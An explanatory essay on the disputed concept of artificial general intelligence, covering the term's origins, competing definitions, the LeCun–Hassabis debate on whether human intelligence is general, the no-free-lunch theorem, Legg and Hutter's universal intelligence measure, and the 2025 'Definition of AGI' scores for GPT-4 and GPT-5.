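# Is there such a thing as general AI? The dispute over the concept, and the argument for working on present and near-term problems

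## What "artificial general intelligence" means and what is disputed about it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose abilities are about as broad as a human's and at least as good. Several leading AI companies have said that they intend to build one. Researchers disagree about which abilities count, how well a system must perform, and which humans it should be compared with. Many think the idea is so muddled that the field should drop it. Many also think that researchers and governments should focus on AI systems that exist now or will soon. The same people often hold both opinions, but either could be true without the other.

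A narrow AI system does one task or a small family of tasks. For example, AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, can only play Go. A general-purpose system can be used for many tasks without being built for each one separately. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are general-purpose, since the same model can draft letters, write software and explain tax rules, though it does some of these things well and others badly. AGI requires a certain level of performance as well as breadth. There is no agreed example of AGI, although OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that its model Astra might be one, or nearly one. A hypothetical example is a single system that could run a mine or a factory, fly an aeroplane, analyse intelligence reports and plan a battle.

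### Where the term came from

Those imaginary tasks come from the first known use of the phrase, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, wrote for a conference in 1997. Gubrud was writing about arms races and wanted to know how the military balance would change once weapons production no longer depended on human workers. By advanced artificial general intelligence he meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can take a human's place in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations. They did not have to be conscious or work like a brain. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes this definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it look broader than it was.

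The phrase then fell out of use until other people invented it again. Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on ambitious projects to build broadly capable machines. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the working title was "Real AI", which he knew would cause trouble. Narrow AI is real AI too, as he said in MIRI's interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, came up with "Artificial General Intelligence". The obvious alternative was "strong AI", but its opposite is "weak AI", a disparaging name for a program that plays excellent chess. The philosopher John Searle had also already used "strong AI" in a different sense, to do with whether machines have minds.

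Goertzel, who spread the term, conceded that "general" was a problem because "no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general", though some systems can be more general than others. Much of the present dispute is about that point. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson objects, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, that the term arbitrarily split the field into people doing meaningful work and people supposedly wasting their time on limited goals. Some of those limited goals, such as game playing, later helped advance machine intelligence.

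Goertzel and Pennachin's book described AGI as having a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, and as able to solve varied problems, including ones it did not know about when it was built. This description doesn't require AGI to outperform humans. George Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) traces how the meaning has since shifted from breadth towards superhuman skill. Early enthusiasts expected machines to surpass humans, but they called that superintelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people who now say AGI mean superintelligence. He treats breadth and skill as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. By that standard AGI arrived years ago, and he and Peter Norvig said so in a 2023 essay.

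In the same year, Meredith Ringel Morris and others at Google DeepMind proposed a scheme called "Levels of AGI", which also separates the dimensions. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises it. The scheme classes AlphaGo as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", with skill at the 99th percentile in one domain. A "Competent" general system would have to match the median skilled adult across most tasks, and the chatbots of 2024 reached only the level below, "Emerging".

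The meaning of the term has shifted, but not cleanly from one definition to another. Gubrud's "rival or surpass" included the higher standard from the start. Some current definitions set a very high bar. METR's *AGI*, an overview from a group that evaluates AI systems, uses the term for AI that can do nearly all work that isn't physical as well as an expert would, even projects that take months. No human is an expert at most kinds of work, so this standard is closer to the abilities of a whole economy of specialists than to those of one person. Other definitions have become less demanding. In *agi (disambiguation)*, the writer Jasmine Sun finds that definitions have gradually moved over the decades towards what can be measured and achieved, and she reports complaints that companies are watering the term down to fit the models they have.

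### Sorting the definitions

Definitions of artificial general intelligence differ on whether a system must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and on which tasks count. This scheme comes from *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and the best-known critic of the term. The paper divides tasks more finely than the three columns below, but three are enough to separate four of the most cited definitions.

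| | Every computable task | Tasks humans can do | Economically valuable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Does the tasks** | Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | *A Definition of AGI* | OpenAI's charter |
| **Can learn the tasks** | | Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency | |

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, by which they meant every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. An agent's score is the sum of its expected success in all of them, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. Nobody can run the full test. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically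 valuable work", and this definition later mattered in the company's contract with Microsoft. François Chollet, a software engineer and researcher, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its prior knowledge and amount of practice, and gives no weight to what it can already do. His column in the table is a judgement call, but he says that he is mainly interested in human-like general intelligence.

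A system can meet one of these definitions and fall short of another. Training on an enormous record of office work might produce a system that does most office work but learns anything unfamiliar slowly and badly. That system could satisfy OpenAI's charter definition but do poorly by Chollet's measure. A system that learned as fast as a bright child, but had so far learned little, would get the opposite result. Two of the four definitions, Legg and Hutter's and Chollet's, are scales without a pass mark, so somebody would still have to decide where on each scale AGI begins.

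Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, ran a version of this comparison on a simplified claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim could hold under definitions based on task performance, but it did not hold under those based on human psychological testing or learning efficiency. Economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that machines were replacing labour. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts deserve little weight now. The disagreement among them is harder to dismiss because, as Aguilera Briones argues, the definitions measure different quantities rather than giving different estimates of the same one.

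### The concept and the priorities

The complaint that AGI is a bad concept can mean at least three things, and different evidence would answer each.

The claim that there is no such thing as general AI can mean that the concept is incoherent, so no possible machine could fit it. LeCun took this view in a December 2025 interview, reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said "There is no such thing as general intelligence", arguing that the phrase really refers to human intelligence, which is specialised. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion more formally. It argues that "human-level" is not a coherent theoretical property, because nobody has fixed the set of tasks, how to add up abilities or what resources are allowed. Even if somebody did, it argues, humans would not count as general in any formal sense.

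The first half of that argument is weaker than it looks, because people can choose a comparison. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would take the same tests as the machine under the same conditions. This choice is somewhat arbitrary, like the choice of a reference population for blood pressure, but it still defines a property that a system can have or lack. Choosing a sample does not settle the other half of the argument, which is about whether such a property deserves the word "general".

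A second complaint is that "AGI" may refer to something real, but nobody has said clearly enough what it is. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, prominent critics of the AI industry, call it a "poorly defined, fuzzy concept" in *The Myth of AGI* (2025). That is a fair description of the term when politicians and executives use it without a definition, but some of the definitions in the table are quite exact.

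Another objection is that the term AGI is useless, even if it has a good definition, because plainer words would do the job better. Some of the people building the technology partly agree. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly questioned whether the term is useful, as Aguilera Briones notes. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, finds it too "religious" and "sci-fi", according to Sun, and prefers "powerful AI", though he is still interested in the technology itself.

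These complaints are separate from the claim that research and policy should concentrate on existing and near-future systems. LeCun's objection to the term AGI, for example, offers no reassurance to people worried about machines more capable than humans, because he expects such machines to be built. In a talk at Columbia University, he said that he hates the term, but he also called human-level machine intelligence both possible and desirable (Columbia Engineering, *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*). "Eventually, machines will surpass human intelligence", he has said, though he thought it would take a while (The Next Web, 2024). He has also said that he expects this in every domain where humans are intelligent. He and his co-authors would replace AGI with the goal of a machine that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do,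 and can also do useful things that humans cannot.

People who accept or use the term AGI can also put present problems first. Sun thinks AGI is more a worldview than a technical milestone, but she plans to keep using the term as shorthand, and she wants attention now on security breaches, job losses, discrimination and other harms that are already happening. Gubrud is a clearer, if unusual, example. He took AGI entirely seriously and defined it, but the practical steps he urged were nuclear disarmament and a treaty against weapons in space, both of which concerned weapons that existed or were close at hand. Someone can also think AGI is a clear idea but put present problems first because they think it is distant.

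Hanna and Bender make both claims and connect them. They argue that the promise of AGI, though vague, helped to motivate the giant data-centre project Stargate and a proposed ten-year moratorium on AI regulation by American states. That claim needs political evidence, because how vague an idea is does not determine whether it distorts policy.

### Contested and empty concepts

The philosopher W. B. Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) gives the classic reason to be cautious about concluding, as critics often do, that there is nothing to define because people disagree over definitions. Gallie imagined a championship in a game rather like skittles, with no points or official judges, where the champions are whichever team plays best. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, another for swerve, and each team's supporters sincerely call it the champion. They can all give good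 reasons, and no argument will end the dispute. Gallie thought that the concepts of art, democracy and social justice are disputed in the same way.

Gallie did not think that every endless argument was about a contested concept in his sense. Such a concept has to name a valued achievement with several parts that people can reasonably rank in different orders, and it has to stay open to revision as circumstances change. The rivals must also know that others dispute their use of it. Gallie added two conditions to separate a contested concept from a merely confused one. The rivals must all claim to carry on the same original exemplar, and it must be plausible that their competition helps the achievement develop.

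AGI meets the first of Gallie's conditions reasonably well. People treat it as a milestone, it has many parts, and people weight those parts according to their values. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that there is no consensus on intelligence because these values conflict. It is less clear that AGI has a shared exemplar, which is another of the conditions. Human intelligence is the natural candidate, but Legg and Hutter passed over it as "far too limited", and LeCun denies that it is general. Aguilera Briones, who also applies Gallie's conditions to AGI, leaves this one undecided.

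Gallie anticipated the objection that if one team is simply trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, they only imagine they are in the same contest. This objection partly applies to AGI. Economic output and speed of learning are different things to measure, and much of the dispute would disappear if speakers said which they meant. They would still disagree about which matters most, and that disagreement resembles Gallie's championship.

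The concept is not empty in either case. Biologists have no agreed definition of life and disagree about whether viruses are alive, but nobody doubts that a horse is alive and a stone is not. Doctors dispute whether health is more than the absence of disease, but they still treat pneumonia. Medical schools have argued for decades over what makes a doctor competent. Bowker and Atkinson (2026) point out in *When I say … essentially contested concept* that examiners must still pass or fail students, and they advise stating the working definition openly and being ready to revise it.

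The comparison with life and health helps the defenders of AGI only up to a point. People can argue about borderline cases of life and health because they agree on the clear ones, such as that a horse is alive and that someone with pneumonia is ill. Everyone agrees that a pocket calculator lacks general intelligence, but the only candidate for an undisputed example of general intelligence, artificial or not, is a human being, and LeCun argues that humans do not qualify.

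## The LeCun–Hassabis dispute: is human intelligence general?

In The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), an interview released on 15 December, LeCun denied that general intelligence exists. He called people's belief that their own intelligence is general "simply an illusion" and gave chess as an example. Humans are terrible at it, he argued, because playing well requires searching a huge tree of possible moves, and human memory is too small for that. He also cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers mastered supposedly intellectual tasks such as calculus decades ago, while robots still can't do what any cat can.

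Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. As The Decoder reports, Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of data it learns from. But he said that in principle, given enough time, memory and data, a general architecture can learn anything computable, and that human brains and AI foundation models both come close to being such architectures. On chess, he thought it amazing that humans had invented it at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Elon Musk posted that Hassabis was right.

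LeCun and Hassabis also disagree about how to build human-level machines and how soon they will come, but that is a separate question from whether human intelligence is general. At Davos in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), LeCun said that training on text alone would never produce human-level machines. He could be right about that and wrong about human intelligence, or the reverse.

### The case that humans are specialists

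LeCun had been making this argument for years. In an older interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*, he illustrates it with an imaginary device that scrambles the million or so nerve fibres running from the eye to the brain. The device always scrambles them in the same way, so the brain receives a fixed but random rearrangement of the picture, containing the same information as the original. LeCun thinks the visual cortex could never learn to read it, because two neighbouring points in the world would now arrive at distant parts of the cortex, where the cells have no connections with each other. Human vision works only because the brain is already wired for pictures in which neighbouring points belong together.

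LeCun then calculates that if each of the million fibres carries a one or a zero, there are 2^1,000,000 possible pictures, and the number of ways to sort them into "yes" and "no" is 2 raised to that number. The visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of these sortings. He is willing to call people general with respect to everything they can imagine, but he thinks that is a very small part of what is possible.

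Goldfeder and colleagues turned this into a position paper in February 2026. They reject two reasons for calling humans general. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can do a seemingly wide range of things, such as plan, move about, handle objects and think abstractly. They answer that these are just the skills that kept our ancestors alive. The second is that humans can specialise in anything, whether medicine, plumbing or advanced mathematics. Their counterexample is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever. They argue that he is good at chess only by human standards, since it is no longer particularly hard to write a program that plays much better.

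The chess example is weak evidence that human intelligence isn't general. It concerns how well humans play, whereas generality concerns how many different things they can learn to do at all. The example also ignores the fact that humans write the chess programs. If people can build a machine that easily beats Carlsen, then people with tools are extremely good at chess, and making tools is a large part of what humans do with their intelligence.

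*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives a more useful chess example. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue, the IBM computer built to play the game, would be useless until its engineers reworked it. An account of generality should capture this difference.

Hassabis's remark about inventing chess has a weakness too, because people invented the game for other people, and a game that human minds couldn't understand would never have caught on. LeCun made a similar point in the lecture that Columbia Engineering reported, saying that we can think only of the problems we are able to imagine. The 747 is better evidence for Hassabis, because nobody designed the physics of flight to suit human minds, and hunting and gathering didn't require anyone to calculate lift.

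### Three tests for a definition

Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition of AGI to be feasible, consistent and assessable. It is feasible if a system could meet it, at least in theory, and consistent if what it calls general really is general. To be assessable, it must provide a clear way to measure progress. By these tests, definitions that refer to humans fail on consistency because humans are specialised, and definitions that cover every computable task fail on feasibility because nothing finite could do them all.

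| Definition of AGI or intelligence | Verdict | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and others) | Not consistent | Human cognition is not general |
| Efficiency at acquiring skills (Chollet) | Not consistent | Chollet admits that humans are general only in a limited sense |
| Nearly any cognitive task humans can do (Hassabis) | Not consistent | It centres on humans and omits physical tasks |
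| Wide range of tasks at human level or above ("Levels of AGI") | Not feasible | It asks for performance rather than adaptation, which finite resources cannot supply |
| Achieving goals in all computable environments (Legg and Hutter) | Not feasible | The set of tasks is too vast |
| Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Not assessable | The list of tasks to test keeps growing |

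The paper lists OpenAI's definition twice. It calls the definition not assessable in the entry for OpenAI, but calls the same words not consistent in the entry for "Levels of AGI", because economic tasks are only a subset of all tasks. The paper explains that some definitions fail in several ways and that it gives only one reason for each.

The paper's argument rests mainly on the consistency test, which depends on taking "general" to mean "covering everything". People rarely use the word that way. A general practitioner, for example, doesn't perform brain surgery. The paper anticipates the objection that this is only semantics. It replies that semantics matter a great deal when a definition sets the goal for a whole field, because researchers who believe that humans are general may aim only to copy humans. This is a sensible worry, but it doesn't reveal a contradiction. Someone who defines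 AGI as matching an educated adult has chosen a limited goal, but a machine could still reach it.

The paper's argument about feasibility starts from the fact that a system has finite energy. If the system divides that energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a finite set will do better. This assumes that the tasks have nothing in common and that effort spent on one does not help with any other. The paper uses the no-free-lunch theorem as mathematical support for this view.

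### The no-free-lunch theorem

The name covers several related results, most of them by David Wolpert in the 1990s. A learner here is any procedure that takes examples with their answers and predicts the answers to new cases. Wolpert proved in 1996 that, averaged over every possible yes/no problem, every learner gets exactly 50% of the unseen cases right. This includes the best learner anyone has built, one that guesses at random, and one that looks for a pattern and then predicts the opposite.

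For example, there are eight possible three-bit inputs, from 000 to 111. A problem assigns yes or no to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible problems. (LeCun's count for the optic nerve is the same calculation with a million bits instead of three.) Suppose a learner has seen that the answer is no for 000, 001, 010 and 011, and yes for 100 and 101. Four of the 256 problems fit these answers, one for each way of filling in the answers for 110 and 111. The obvious pattern, that the answer is yes whenever the first bit is 1, gives yes for both and is only one of the four.

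| True answer for 110 | True answer for 111 | Learner that follows the pattern (guesses yes, yes) | Learner that defies it (guesses no, no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 2 right | 0 right |
| yes | no | 1 right | 1 right |
| no | yes | 1 right | 1 right |
| no | no | 0 right | 2 right |
| **Average** | | **1 of 2** | **1 of 2** |

Any other pair of guesses produces the same average, and so does any other set of six answers, so the result holds across all 256 problems. A cleverer learner would do no better on average, because the four remaining problems all match everything it has seen.

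The result depends on treating the four problems as equally likely. Suppose instead that the simple rule is true half the time, and that the other three possibilities share the remaining half equally. The learner that follows the pattern then gets two thirds of its guesses right on average, and the one that guesses against it gets one third.

Another version of the theorem involves no averaging and suits LeCun's argument better. For every learner, there is some problem on which it will probably do badly while another learner does perfectly, so no learner is the best at everything. This rules out AGI if AGI must be unbeatable at every possible task, but none of the definitions that the 2026 paper criticises requires that.

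### One learner, many problems

The standard reply to the theorem is that real problems are not a random draw from all possible ones. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) formalized and tested this claim in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. The four researchers, including Andrew Gordon Wilson, are at New York University, where LeCun is also a professor.

They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of data. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them. A typical record of coin tosses has no description much shorter than itself. Nearly all possible strings are like the coin tosses, and fewer than one in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more. So an average over all possible problems is nearly an average over noise, where there is nothing to learn.

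In most of the real datasets they tried, both tables and images, the researchers could compress the answers to well below the size that random answers would need. They then tested whether learning systems favour structured answers even in fields they were not designed for. They took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained a convolutional network on these images. Such networks, which LeCun did much to develop, are designed on the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, which is meaningless in a converted table. The networks still did well, and their bias towards simple solutions accounted for nearly all of that success.

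This experiment is directly relevant to the scrambled optic nerve because LeCun compares the wiring of the visual cortex to a convolutional network. A learner built around one assumption learned from data that violated it. LeCun may still be right about the eye, since a row of a table is much easier to cope with than a million scrambled nerve fibres. But the experiment undermines the general inference that a learner built for one kind of data can't learn from any other kind.

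Language models also have a bias towards simplicity. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI published in 2020, gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas, and the effect was stronger in larger versions. Even untrained GPT-2 networks, with random settings, were biased towards simple, repetitive sequences.

Some problems may still need different tools, but a machine can choose among them. Goldblum and colleagues calculated that if someone tested 100 million models on 20,000 cases and kept the best, there would be a more than 99% probability that that model's error rate on new cases was within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on the test. They also combined a small image network, which did well when training data was scarce, with a large one, which did well when it was plentiful. With a built-in preference for the small network, the combination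 could handle both situations.

They conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems "should play no part" in deciding how specialised a model should be. The evidence is strong for the problems they studied, which involve predicting answers in fixed datasets. It doesn't show that one system can do every human job, and it wasn't meant to.

Goldfeder and colleagues have better evidence for specialisation than the theorem. Training one model on several tasks can make it worse at each of them if the tasks compete for the same capacity. Some large models send each query to a specialised part of the network. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, made its leap by concentrating on a single scientific problem. Goldfeder and colleagues expect an AI that both predicts protein shapes and folds laundry to do worse at each task than a system specialised for it, unless the AI specialises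 internally.

That seems plausible, but the exception matters, because a system that contains many specialised parts and picks the right one for each job has a wide range as a whole. A system can also be general even if a specialist beats it at every task. The paper's evidence is mostly about which design performs best for a given amount of computing, so it could help a company decide what to build, but it doesn't establish whether general intelligence exists.

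### Universal intelligence and its reference machine

The idea that Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing with general intelligence has an exact definition, and Hassabis's DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg helped to write it. Legg and Hutter give an agent this score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent. It can be anything that looks at the history of its observations, rewards and actions and then chooses its next action.
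- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, that sends the agent observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could in principle calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of its shortest description.
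- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight. Each extra bit of description halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58. Legg and Hutter wanted a score that would favour agents that tend to choose the simpler answer. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher, because a great many environments have simple regularities it can exploit.

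Some decision theorists object to this foundation. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

The no-free-lunch theorem does not apply because the weights are unequal, as Legg and Hutter pointed out in 2007 in reply to a critic who had used the theorem against them. The 2026 paper's verdict of "not feasible" therefore needs another basis. It has a partial one, because no computer could run AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score by taking every computable environment into account at once. But a scale can be useful even if nobody can reach the top of it. A bigger practical obstacle is that no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so testers could only estimate an agent's score from a sample of environments.

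Legg and Hutter were closer to LeCun than to Hassabis on whether human intelligence is general. They wrote that much of the brain is set up to process signals from the human senses "and thus is quite specialised". They also wondered whether people would score much better than some existing learning algorithms on the measure of universal intelligence they had invented. If LeCun means only that humans lack universal intelligence, he is making a point that Legg and Hutter suggested 18 years before the dispute.

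The formula has a worse problem than the difficulty of calculating it. The length of the shortest description depends on the language used, which the theory represents by a "reference machine". Switching to a different reference machine changes every length by no more than a fixed number of bits. Mathematicians can often ignore such a difference, but here each bit doubles or halves a weight, so the change can be enormous.

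Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of weights can distort the scores. They imagined an environment in which the agent's first move leads either to "heaven", with full reward for ever, or to "hell", with no reward for ever. A perverse but mathematically legitimate choice of weights gives this environment 99.9% of the total, so every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on that one move. By similar constructions they proved that AIXI, supposedly the most intelligent agent possible, can score as close as you like to the minimum, while any behaviour a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, can come just as close to the maximum.

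Hutter thus co-wrote a proof that his own measure is, in the paper's words, "entirely subjective". He and Legg had noticed in 2007 that the measure depends on the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents if the machine was simple. They may be right in practice, because the 2015 results rely on bizarre machines that Leike and Hutter themselves call unnatural. But Leike and Hutter knew of no principled way to say which machines are natural, and the one serious attempt they describe had failed. Somebody therefore has to decide which environments count as simple, much as an exam designer has to choose the questions.

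### What a Turing machine can learn

Hassabis's argument relies on the Turing machine, the mathematician Alan Turing's model of a computer, which has unlimited memory and can carry out any procedure that any computer can. He reasons that if brains approximate such machines, they can learn anything computable. He was not claiming that humans score well on the scale above.

This argument has some merit. A patient person with enough paper could work through any program by hand, including a chess program that beats Carlsen, even if each move took longer than a lifetime. Chimpanzees can't do that. But carrying out a procedure is different from learning one. A 1980s home computer with unlimited memory would also be a Turing machine, and nobody would call it intelligent for that reason.

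Taken literally, the claim that one system can learn anything computable is false. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones, a second program can run the predictor at every step and output the opposite digit. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor gets every digit wrong, no matter how much time, memory and data it has. This argument doesn't refute Hassabis's claim if learning includes instruction, since somebody could explain to the system how the sequence is generated. The claim is then about what a system can do with a good enough teacher, which is still interesting but much weaker.

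Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are even approximately equivalent to Turing machines. They think it would hardly matter if brains were, because people have finite memory, time and attention and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. "We feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots", they write. The same limits apply to the AI models that Hassabis mentioned. Goldblum and colleagues cite a proof that transformers, the networks behind large language models, are not equivalent to Turing machines even when they reason step by step, because they can process only a limited amount of text at once. They suggest that external memory might help.

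The reply about finite resources is correct, but it doesn't show that humans in particular are specialised, because it applies to every physical system. Storing the answers to an arbitrary yes/no question about million-bit pictures would take a table with 2^1,000,000 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No physical system could handle more than a vanishingly small fraction of such questions. By this measure, Kasparov, Deep Blue and every machine that anyone will ever build are equally narrow.

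LeCun's mathematical arguments rule out one sense of "general", in which a system is good at every possible problem, but few people who want to build AGI mean that. Universal intelligence is a more careful version of the same ambition, but it is not a neutral measure because somebody has to choose the reference machine. Hassabis's argument supports another sense, in which people can follow any procedure given unlimited time and paper, but that is too low a standard for intelligence. Most definitions in use rely on a more ordinary sense, in which a system is general if it can learn to handle a wide range of structured real-world problems, including ones nobody prepared it for.

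Humans are fairly general in that sense, and Deep Blue is not. LeCun's arguments don't contradict this, and he comes close to granting it when he says that people are general with respect to what they can imagine. His arguments are a good reason to distrust the word "general" when somebody uses it without specifying a range of tasks, but they don't show that AGI is incoherent.

### Adaptable instead of general

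Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a machine that can learn to outdo humans. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns new skills. They say this is closest to Chollet's definition, but without the word "general" or humans as the benchmark.

The proposal easily passes the paper's consistency test because it involves no claim of generality. It does less well on the other two tests. One system might learn languages in an hour and welding in a year, while another does the reverse, so ranking them by speed of learning requires somebody to decide how much each task counts. The authors also acknowledge that they have not defined "useful". They mention economic value and social agreement as possible standards and leave the choice to others. The choice of reference machine leaves the same gap in universal intelligence.

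Feasibility raises a different problem. The paper's slogan is that protein folding and laundry folding should go to different AIs, yet the definition requires an intelligence that can learn to outdo humans at both. Both can hold if one system acquires broad background knowledge and then produces a specialist for each job. The paper suggests getting that knowledge by self-supervised learning, in which a system trains on unlabelled data by predicting parts of it from other parts. It also suggests adding a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions so that the system can plan. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* describes a step in this direction from June 2025, a system called V-JEPA 2 that learned from a vast amount of internet video and a small amount of robot data.

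They are much less hopeful about language models that produce text one piece at a time, because errors accumulate. If each piece has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that 100 pieces are all correct is 0.99^100, or about 37%. But this calculation assumes that errors are never corrected, so it doesn't apply to a system that can check its work and fix its mistakes.

LeCun has since made adaptability central to his definition of intelligence. In 2026, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he said that people show real intelligence when they solve a new problem without prior training, and he quoted a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget: intelligence is "what you do when you don't know". He presumably means without training on that particular problem, since the three-bit example shows that a learner with no prior assumptions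 has no reason to prefer one guess to another. Goertzel and Pennachin similarly described AGI as able to solve problems that were unknown when it was built.

A machine that could quickly learn to outperform people at any human task would count as AGI to most people who use the term, and it would alarm most people who fear AGI.

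## Scoring AI on a theory of human abilities: the 2025 "Definition of AGI"

Anyone who takes human ability as the standard for AGI still has to say which abilities count and how to test them. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme of 2023 left much of that open. Its six levels, from "No AI" to "Superhuman", depended on what a system could demonstrably do and not on how it did it. Morris, the lead author, told Scientific American that people appreciated having a "very practical, empirical definition". But the scheme asked for skill at a wide range of tasks without listing them, as Benjamin Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?*

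In October 2025 Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors published *A Definition of AGI*. The paper divides the abilities of a well-educated adult into ten domains, sets tests for each, and adds up the results into an "AGI Score", on which 100% counts as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%. The co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner; Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of large language models; and Kevin McGrew, one of the psychologists who developed the theory of human abilities behind the ten domains.

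### The theory behind the list

That theory, called Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory after three psychologists, goes back to 1904, when Charles Spearman began analysing how people's scores on different tests, mostly of school-like tasks, correlated with each other (OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* traces the history). His successors gave many more tests to many more people and grouped the tests whose scores rose and fell together. For example, vocabulary correlates more strongly with knowledge of history than with the ability to rotate shapes in one's head, so the theory puts vocabulary and history under one broad ability and shape rotation under another.

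The result is a hierarchy with more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom, a layer of broad abilities in the middle, and general intelligence at the top. Most major intelligence tests that psychologists give one-on-one now follow this hierarchy, openly or implicitly.

McGrew's list of broad abilities has 16 entries. Hendrycks's group left out six physical or sensory ones, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), because they wanted to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and limbs. They also combined the list's two entries for knowledge into one and split its single entry for long-term memory into storing and retrieving.

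### What the two models scored

Each domain is worth ten percentage points.

| Domain | Examples of what a system must do | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Get top marks in Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for college credit | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Count the r's in "raspberry", find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from basic arithmetic up to calculus | 4 | 10 |
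| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind an unfamiliar pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reverse a list, answer questions about a film it has just watched | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a phone number, a face or a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in a minute, avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Read a clock, notice that an aeroplane has a wing missing | 0 | 4 |
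| Auditory processing | Transcribe noisy speech, judge whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Read, copy and do sums quickly, react to a flash | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Many of the points depend on pass marks. In one part of the reasoning domain, a system takes a picture version and a word version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a classic test of spotting patterns. On each version, it gets no points if it does worse than the average person, one if it does better, and two if it reaches the top tenth. Visual reasoning is scored more strictly. A system must score above 80% on each of five benchmarks to get any of the two points.

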